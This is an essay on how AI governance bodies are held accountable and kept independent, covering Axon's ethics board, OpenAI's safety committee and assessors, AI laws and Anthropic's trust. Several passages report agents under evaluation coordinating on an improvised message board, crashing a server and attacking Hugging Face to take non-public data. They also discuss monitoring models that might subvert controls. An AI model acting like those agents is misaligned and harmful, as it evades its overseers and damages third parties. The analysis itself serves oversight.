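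Bietti disagrees with the cruder critics about what has gone wrong. She sees ethics as a way of examining reasons, which helps people choose between laws as well as between company policies. Critics who call a board a sham are making a moral argument themselves. She thinks ethical inquiry loses moral value when people pursue it only for something else, such as a better reputation. A company with that motive has little reason to continue once the inquiry reaches an unwelcome answer.

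Bietti's version is more useful for judging a particular board. If every ethics board is a sham by definition, nothing a board does can count in its favour. Bietti asks whether a board's decisions can constrain what the company does for profit, and the answer may differ between boards.

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The first eight members included academics, a privacy specialist, a sheriff and a police chief. Axon promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work.

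The board could only advise, but for several years Axon often took its advice. The company kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media sites, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). On the board's recommendation, Axon also arranged bias training for its AI developers.

Axon also used the board to promote its products. When it announced an automated licence plate reader, it told customers that the system incorporated the board's guidelines and quoted a board member, the law professor Barry Friedman.

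The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. In spring 2022, members voted 8–4 to recommend against the pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls the pilot would need and began writing a public report.

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to place in schools and other public buildings, along with cameras and AI surveillance that would activate the drones. Axon's ethics board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Friedman, by then the board's chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without the consultation that the board's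 operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

Nine members resigned within days. One of them told Reuters about the resignations before Axon announced on 5 June that it was pausing the project (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). The nine published their reasons the next day. They had accepted that they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but this time, they wrote, the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

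Schuett and colleagues count eleven members on the board, but the vote and later press reports imply twelve. If there were twelve, at least one of the nine who resigned had not supported the recommendation against the pilot. That member may have objected more to how Axon acted than to armed drones in general.

Smith defended the idea, arguing that the only response to a mass shooter at present is another person with a gun (Fortune, 2022). He also denied that Axon was exploiting the shootings (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). When he paused the project, he told AP (2022) that the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation".

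In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on only "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

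Axon remained interested in armed drones. In April 2023 it wrote that robots might one day carry "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. By September it still had no Taser drone for sale and said the idea was at an early stage.

### Does Axon fit the argument?

Much of this story supports the ethics washing argument. Axon used the board's name to promote a product, ignored the board on a decision that mattered to its chief executive, and replaced it with a body that looks weaker. But the old board did get Axon to change products, which a board that exists purely for show would not do. A critic could answer that Axon gave up little by avoiding facial recognition, since the technology was controversial and refusing it was good publicity.

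Axon's ethics board doesn't seem to have reduced demands for legislation. Its members promoted legislation on licence plate readers, and Friedman used Axon's own press release to criticise the government for failing to regulate them. Ryan Calo, another member who resigned, later told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Serving on the board gave them a better platform to call for laws, although its existence may still have reassured some legislators.

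People can also use a company's promises against its management, even if the company made them for show. The nine members could accuse Axon of breaking a commitment only because it had made one. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, then proposed that Axon end the drone project, and complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from its ethics board. Axon opposed the proposal, arguing that drones could save lives.

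A weak board can still gain binding power, because a company that has followed its advice for years might find it easier to accept a rule that it must do so. Axon's board never gained that power. Its members built up influence over four years and lost it in a week, because Axon could ignore the rule that it must consult them. Advisory board members who have management's goodwill should probably use it to obtain a rule that somebody else can enforce.

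A company's reasons for creating a body don't determine what the body does. Axon may have wanted publicity in 2018 and still chosen members who would vote against its plans. A sincere company can make its board useless by giving it too little time or information. Bietti grants that companies may have good intentions but still finds their ethics efforts too limited. A better test than motive is whether the company has ever dropped something it wanted to do because of the body's advice.

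### When resigning works

Outside experts who join a company's board lend it credibility. People who can't inspect the company know that the experts have reputations to protect, and may assume they would leave if something were badly wrong. When the experts resign, they withdraw that assurance and reveal something the public couldn't see. Until members of Axon's ethics board resigned, a city council buying the company's cameras in early 2022 might have thought that the board would have a say in any plan to put weapons in schools.

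It is hard to tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause. Smith attributed it to "feedback" without saying whose. A critic of the project told Gizmodo that it had taken "a massive public outcry" as well as the resignations. Pausing was also easy because Axon had no drone ready to sell. Members who resign over a finished product with signed contracts would probably meet more resistance.

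A threat to resign is more effective the more the company relies on the members' reputations. Axon sells to public agencies, which answer to voters, so it could lose business if respected experts publicly lost faith in it. Nine members also resigned together and published their reasons, which made their departure harder to attribute to personal circumstances than one quiet resignation would have been.

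A threat to resign works best if nobody has to carry it out, but the Axon members' pleas did not stop the announcement, and they resigned. Smith may have expected them to stay, since they had stayed after earlier disagreements. Members who resign whenever a company rejects their advice will soon have no influence, but management can safely ignore members who would never resign. The Axon members sensibly tolerated rejection and left when the company stopped consulting them.

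They could use the threat only once. In January 2023, the former members argued in a published report that a human should make every decision to use force and that local lawmakers should have to approve the drones. By then, Axon had chosen their successors.

Employees on an internal body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have less leverage when they threaten to leave than outside assessors such as Apollo Research. The employees would lose their salaries, and probably few people outside the company would recognise their names. Outside assessors have reputations of their own, and the public would notice if Apollo left OpenAI without publishing the two reports it has promised.

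## Accountability: who must answer to whom

The members of Axon's ethics board resigned because they could not make the company answer for breaking its promise to consult them. An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum can be a person or an institution, such as a court, a parliament or a board of directors. Axon's ethics board could question and judge the company, but Axon didn't have to reply, and the members could impose no consequence except resigning.

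The definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. At the time, people used "accountability" for almost any good quality in government. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability existed in a particular case.

Suppose criminals use a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers. In Bovens's terms, the executive who approved the release is the actor, and a committee of directors is the forum. The executive must explain what he knew about the model and why he approved its release. The committee asks about test results he left out, concludes that he was careless, and takes away his power to approve releases. If the committee had accepted his explanation and not punished him, it would still have held him to account, because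 Bovens requires only that the actor may face consequences.

An accountability gap exists when a body or its company holds power but at least one part of this relation is missing. For example, if the executive can refuse to hand over the test results, the committee can't judge him properly, however severe its penalties are.

### Transparency, responsibility and control

A company that publishes a report on a model's dangers is being transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and act if the answers are bad. Accountability can also exist without public transparency, as when an executive answers to directors in private.

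Responsibility concerns who caused something or had a duty to prevent it. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment may be responsible for a model's escape even if nobody asks her about it. Her chief executive may have to answer for the escape despite never having heard of the environment.

Control is the ability to determine what happens. Engineers who can switch off a training run control it, while a judge who hears a lawsuit a year later does not. Bovens sees accountability as mostly retrospective, though people who expect to explain themselves later often behave better beforehand. A review committee can have the power to control decisions without the power to hold people to account, or the reverse. It uses the first when it stops a release and the second when it makes executives justify a test that went wrong.

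### Who should do the judging

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about who the forum should be. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, 2005) describes two models. In the delegation model, the people who entrusted someone with power judge how it is used, while in the participation model, the people affected by it do. The World Bank looks fairly accountable under the delegation model, because it answers to the governments that fund it, but much less so under the participation model, where its judges would include villagers whose homes will be flooded by a reservoir it paid for.

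Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that can make powerful organisations pay for misconduct even where nobody can vote them out.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost, and how | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors, through careers | OpenAI's leadership can decline to reappoint a member of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Supervisory | One organisation that oversees another, by restricting it or removing its leaders | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can remove directors of the for-profit company |
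| Fiscal | Funders, through money | Meta can decline to renew the Oversight Board's funding |
| Legal | Courts, through orders and penalties | California has asked a judge to order changes at OpenAI |
| Market | Customers and investors, by going elsewhere | Users can switch to a rival's model |
| Peer | Similar organisations, by withdrawing cooperation | Developers can stop sharing security information with a careless rival |
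| Public reputational | The press and the public, through loss of esteem | Newspapers can report that a committee ignored a warning |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegation. Market, peer and reputational accountability involve participation, but the participants may not be the people harmed. The hospital in the example may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case it can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

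A review body can occupy both positions in Bovens's accountability relation. It is the forum when executives answer to it, and the actor when it answers for its own work. People who ask whether a committee is "accountable" often confuse the two. Executives might fear a committee that answers to nobody, or ignore one that reports on them to the board every quarter.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

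OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior technical staff, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). After Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, six of the ten members worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing. Altman was both an actor, who had to answer for those decisions, and a member of the forum that reviewed them.

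The committee changed after its review. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) described it as an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Nakasone and two more directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman and the technical staff were no longer members. The company's leaders would now brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

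OpenAI had made these changes voluntarily and could have reversed them. Reversing them became harder in October 2025, when the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Attorneys general supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware not to object. Bonta's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he and OpenAI's nonprofit entered into on 27 October. Jennings issued a similar statement.

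Under the Delaware terms, as summarised by Delaware News (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than the one for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against other interests. OpenAI's directors may not weigh those profits on safety and security matters.

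Several other conditions require the for-profit company to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission and to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The leaders of both organisations must meet the attorneys general regularly. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit board but can observe its meetings.

Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had. He may be right, but the agreements also changed who could object if OpenAI took those powers away. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, doesn't reflect the committee's power to halt a release, so anyone relying on it will think the committee is weaker than it is.

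The extent of the committee's power is still uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, notes that the committee's right to approve the company's actions is contractual and that OpenAI has not disclosed the wording. The attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include every action and decision of the committee's members, as Not For Private Gain had reported. This definition helps the committee once it has taken up a subject, but not with subjects that nobody brings to it.

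### Has the committee ever used its power?

A week after the agreements, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he declined to say, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. He did say that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

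The answer came out six months later because of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay." He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, a campaign otherwise critical of the committee, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

Kolter's sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee does something. It also makes the earlier refusal look unnecessary, because the number of delays reveals nothing about the committee's discussions. The committee has reason to keep those discussions private, since executives may speak less frankly if they expect their words to be published. Kolter gave the number only when he had to answer questions in a court case brought by one of OpenAI's competitors.

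The table applies Bovens's parts to the committee in both of its positions.

| Part | OpenAI's executives answering to the committee | The committee answering to others |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | No gap: executives are the actor and the committee is the forum | Partial gap: it answers to the nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit to two attorneys general, but most people whom a model might harm have no forum |
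| Duty to explain | Partial gap: leaders brief it on major releases, but OpenAI hasn't said what they must report about failed tests | Gap: it has no known duty to publish its decisions |
| Questioning | Partial gap: it can require reports, but its members are part-time and have no known staff of their own | Partial gap: the attorneys general can ask questions, in private |
| Judgement | No gap: it can find a model too dangerous even if OpenAI's thresholds allow release | Partial gap: the board can judge its work, but has published no standard for doing so |
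| Consequences | No gap on paper: it can halt a release | Partial gap: the board can presumably replace its members, and a state can sue the nonprofit |

The committee can hold others to account much more effectively than it can be held to account itself. Its other three members also sit on the for-profit board, so when the nonprofit's directors judge the committee, they are largely judging themselves.

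The attorneys general are the best outside body to hold the committee to account. Their agreements let California hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and Bonta has shown that he is willing to go to court. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK reports that he wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would be minor for OpenAI unless there were very many violations. If he wins, the foundation and the company will pay, but the committee's members may face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

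Bonta also brings the committee somewhat closer to the participation model, because Californians elect him and some of them could be victims of an attack. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites. Australians can't vote in California, and a California attorney general has little reason to ask the committee what it did to protect them.

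### When nobody tells the committee

Bovens treats providing information as part of the actor's duty to explain. Information deserves separate treatment for AI developers, because a committee with every formal power can still fail if it doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how this could happen. According to a timeline that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, agents under test had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack came soon afterwards. The company realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported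 the attack.

At each of these points, employees made a decision about safety, and any of them would have been a sensible time to tell the committee. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone did. The decisions may have looked too small to report. A rule that requires briefings on "major model releases" encourages that view, because none of these decisions involved releasing a model.

Executives can also misinform colleagues about what a review body requires. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case about an internal safety board that reviewed new models. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Sam Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip that board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects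 Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict doesn't settle who was right about this conversation. Only the board itself should be able to confirm that a model is exempt from review, and it should do so in writing, which would have made this dispute less likely.

A committee could depend less on executives if it had its own staff with access to incident logs. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin is also one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, which ten months later found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and called the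 nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's oversight. The description is still odd, because the Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit.

### The dismissed researchers

A committee can also hear bad news from employees. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October the three published their letter to the company's oversight bodies. According to Financial Express, the recipients were members of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

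OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes.

The researchers describe reasons that sound much less serious. The Indian Express (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI's one stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which it gave only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking anything. Wang said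 the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive at once.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and a company can't always publish the evidence against a former employee. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves well. Even if OpenAI's denial is true, its staff could still be afraid, because an engineer who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure that she isn't doing it too.

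The Safety and Security Committee could read the investigation's file in private, which neither the press nor the public can do. It could ask which policy each researcher had broken, and whether others had done the same and kept their jobs. If it then published a paragraph on whether safety work had played any part in the dismissals, staff would have better evidence than the company's own denial. Nothing known about the committee obliges it to do this, and employees can write to it but can't make it answer.

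In their letter, the three researchers also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI agreed in principle with both requests.

### The embedded assessors

Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued.

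Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert controls and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

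Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire are not equally free to publish what they find. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. According to thezvi, Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public otherwise learns least about those models. Goodfire will publish some of its findings as the work goes on.

Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. thezvi welcomes the programme and calls the four organisations good choices, but points out that they have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, that their engagements are short, and that none of them will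 check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni wrote that he had watched auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

OpenAI can say in its defence that this is only a first phase and that nobody has yet settled the norms for such work. Transluce is due to return in early 2027 with broader access, including to information about how test results influence releases. "Employee-level access" is vaguer than it sounds, because OpenAI's employees presumably don't all see the same things. The company announced in 2024 that it would divide up information more strictly internally.

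METR had already been more precise in October, when it wrote that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee "studying similar questions". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal. If the September pledge is read METR's way, the November terms don't meet it. OpenAI did not mention the pledge in its announcement and instead linked the assessments to the voluntary White House accord, as ITPro reports.

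Outside investigators need enough time and staff as well as access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. Apollo's six people will have four months, which should help.

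A developer can also give evaluators more freedom than the November terms do without obvious damage. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Every assessor should be able to include such a statement, because it helps readers judge how much to trust the rest of the report.

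In Bovens's terms, Apollo and METR can question OpenAI and judge it, but the only consequence they can impose is damage to its reputation. Their reports could be part of a stronger accountability relation if they went straight to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee would also gain a source of information that executives don't write.

### What the law adds

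Three laws address some of these gaps. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice, which companies may sign, describes how to meet them.

| Gap | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company needn't explain its safety process | Closed: large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Mostly closed: the EU's AI Office receives the details, and the public may get a summary | Closed from 2027, on similar terms |
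| Outsiders don't learn of incidents | Partly closed: the state must hear within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly closed: the AI Office must hear within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Partly closed: the state must hear within 72 hours |
| Nobody outside can impose consequences | Partly closed: fines of up to $1 million per violation | Closed: fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and power to restrict or recall a model | Partly closed: fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
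| The review body needn't disclose its decisions | Open | Partly closed: the company must give the AI Office its reasons for accepting a risk | Open |
| People affected have no forum | Open | Mostly open: companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office | Open |

The laws mainly make the company accountable to governments and do much less to make its review bodies accountable to anyone. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance, but it doesn't require a committee that can stop a release, or a statement of what the committee decided. The EU Code goes further by requiring developers that sign it to assign oversight of severe risks to a suitable part of the board and provide adequate resources. A committee of part-time directors without staff might struggle to meet that standard.

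The incident rules also have gaps. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a much larger catastrophe. An escape that injures nobody may count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies.

SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The law also requires an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach the directors at least every quarter, which partly closes the information gap for a board committee. But it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so Korbak's internal warnings might count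 for more in court than his conversations with METR, even though those conversations were part of his job.

A law that enforces a company's own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI promised less in May 2026, when it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The campaign could not find some of the older Preparedness Framework's commitments in the new document, such as the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical capability until safeguards are in place. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely concerns models it releases. If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the older framework, SB 53's requirement to follow the published framework may not apply.

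Bonta's lawsuit suggests another way to enforce such promises. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, and a company can mislead the public with a voluntary document as easily as with a compulsory one. If the court agrees, developers may have to defend any safety commitment they publish. That might lead them to keep their commitments or to publish fewer of them.

OpenAI has proposed expanding California's requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that this could force competitors to invest significantly more in safety staff, so the proposal may benefit both safety and OpenAI's market position.

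### A named decider and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find accountability gaps without waiting for legislation. It calls for every developer to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for approving it; who outside the company checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

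Rosenbacke and colleagues also specify what counts as an answer. It must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that somebody has used, or tested in front of an independent observer. If a company has neither used nor tested a stop, they would prefer that it say so rather than describe a process.

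OpenAI's committee does fairly well on this test. It has a named chair, its current powers date from October 2025, and Kolter has given a number. It is less clear whether the committee has the required power to stop, because Rosenbacke and colleagues specifically exclude a power to "request a delay", and Kolter used almost those words both in his interview and in court. He may have been politely describing an order that OpenAI had to obey. The undisclosed contract would show whether the company could have refused.

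The demand for a named person addresses what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which dozens of people contribute to a decision and each can truthfully say it wasn't theirs. OpenAI's failure to say who held back GPT-6.1 Astra is a mild example because the decision was cautious, but the same silence would be much worse after a disastrous release.

A person named as responsible for a decision, and who expects blame, will choose the option that is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this and compare it to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the decider on whether he or she disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, regardless of the outcome. That is the right standard, but it will be hard to maintain after a catastrophe, when the public will want somebody to punish. A company could also name a junior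 executive to take the blame for a decision the chief executive made. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that the named person be senior and that there be a record of everyone who contributed to the decision.

A tested stop is the better of the two ideas because it can expose problems that no document would reveal. A committee could order an unannounced halt to a small training run while an outside assessor times how long it takes to stop every copy of the model. The exercise might show that the engineers on duty don't recognise the committee's authority, or that agents keep running on a forgotten server. It can't show whether executives would obey an order that cost them billions. The two real delays are better evidence of that.

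Rosenbacke and colleagues support their approach with fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to bank supervision. They think almost all of these began as one rule adopted by one party. But a list of mechanisms that became famous can't show how often a modest first step led to nothing more. They concede that none of the theories they cite establishes that their measures will work. They also disclose that three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

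The plan begins with voluntary publication, so a developer with something to hide can decline. It then relies on market accountability, in which investors and customers refuse to deal with that developer, but these people may be making a great deal of money from it. The proposal is still worth adopting because it takes so little work. OpenAI could state on a single page who approves each release, whether the Safety and Security Committee can overrule that person, and which two models it delayed. If a developer won't publish such a page, outsiders have a reason to doubt that its committee can stop a release.

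## Independence: who appoints, pays, informs and can abolish the body

A committee with the power to stop a release will rarely use it if the executives it would overrule can replace its members. An outsider can judge how independent a body is by asking whether the people it checks can appoint or remove its members, control its funding, decide what information it receives, or abolish it.

A body is often strong on one of these points and weak on another. Meta's Oversight Board has money that Meta can't take back, but it depends on Meta for further funding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably learns more about unreleased models than any outside panel could, but the company's leadership appoints its members. OpenAI can't abolish Apollo Research, but it controls what Apollo sees.

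A member appointed by the chief executive may still oppose him if he can't remove her, much as judges sometimes rule against the presidents who appointed them. Independence also depends on money, both the body's budget and any financial stake its members have in the company. A reviewer who owns shares in the company could lose money by delaying a launch, even if her committee is well funded.

Adding these parts into a score would be misleading, because one missing part can make the others useless. Google's external council might have become quite independent in other respects if Google had not been able to close it. Executives don't usually need to abolish a committee to weaken it, because they can send it less information, which attracts much less attention.

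### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust because its founders thought that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough if ordinary stockholders still chose the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called it "a different kind of stockholder", with power over the board and no financial interest in the company.

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, such as someone's children, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries because it is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve a goal instead. Its purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance that purpose with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people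 its conduct affects.

The trustees' power comes from special shares called Class T stock, which let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman write that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. (They helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are well informed but not neutral.) Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

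Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have elected their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Short terms threaten independence less here than on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because fellow trustees decide who stays. A lone dissenter could still lose her seat if her colleagues found her troublesome.

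The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. A trustee will find it hard to dispute a refusal when she hasn't seen the document, even though these exceptions sound sensible. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by promising the trust a quarterly report on its compliance with the policy, including any deficiencies.

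The trust doesn't approve models or run the business. Anthropic expected the directors to make the important decisions, knowing that a majority of them would answer to the trust as well as to other stockholders. Unlike the trustees, these directors may have a financial stake in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder who holds one of the trust's seats on the board, has 9,410 shares as restricted stock units. They were worth about $780,000 at the IPO price, a small sum for a billionaire. A charitable fund he established also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. He wouldn't profit personally from that investment, but he might still care how much the fund has to give away.

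Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust or its rights. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, because after that the trustees would have been negotiating with people they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and argued that a new kind of institution is rarely right at the first attempt.

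### The argument that the trust may be powerless

In 2024, critics argued that the failsafe might leave the trust with no real power. Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority had to be or who held the votes. If a few investors had enough votes to form it, the trustees could act only with those investors' approval. The investors might never need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose would avoid confronting them. Critics also treated the secrecy as evidence for their view, since they saw little reason for Anthropic to withhold the percentage unless it was embarrassing.

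AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and checked these worries against it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The provisions that protect the trust could be changed in two ways, both of which became harder in November 2025.

| Route in the 2024 charter | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by type of share | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the shares from the first major funding round (Series A), and of other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of other voting preferred shares |
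| One combined vote | 75% of all votes, leaving out the trust's | 85% of all votes, leaving out the trust's |

Either route also required at least 75 percent of the directors to agree. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support the change. On a board of seven, it would have meant six directors, including at least three of the four chosen by the trust.

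This answers the simplest version of the criticism well. AI Lab Watch found no major flaw in the charter and considered that slightly good news. Anthropic lawyer Brian Israel also said in 2024 that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so two of the company's largest investors couldn't contribute to a supermajority.

Another reply is that the trust has used its power, though electing directors whom the company also likes doesn't show that the trustees could win a dispute. The first director the trust chose, Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, although a seat was due to be filled in September 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority.

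Investors' decision to fund the company is weak evidence about the trust's legal powers. Some sceptics doubt that investors would have put in billions of dollars if the trustees could halt the company's main business. But investors often accept a chance of losing everything if the possible gain is large enough, and they may have thought a long halt unlikely.

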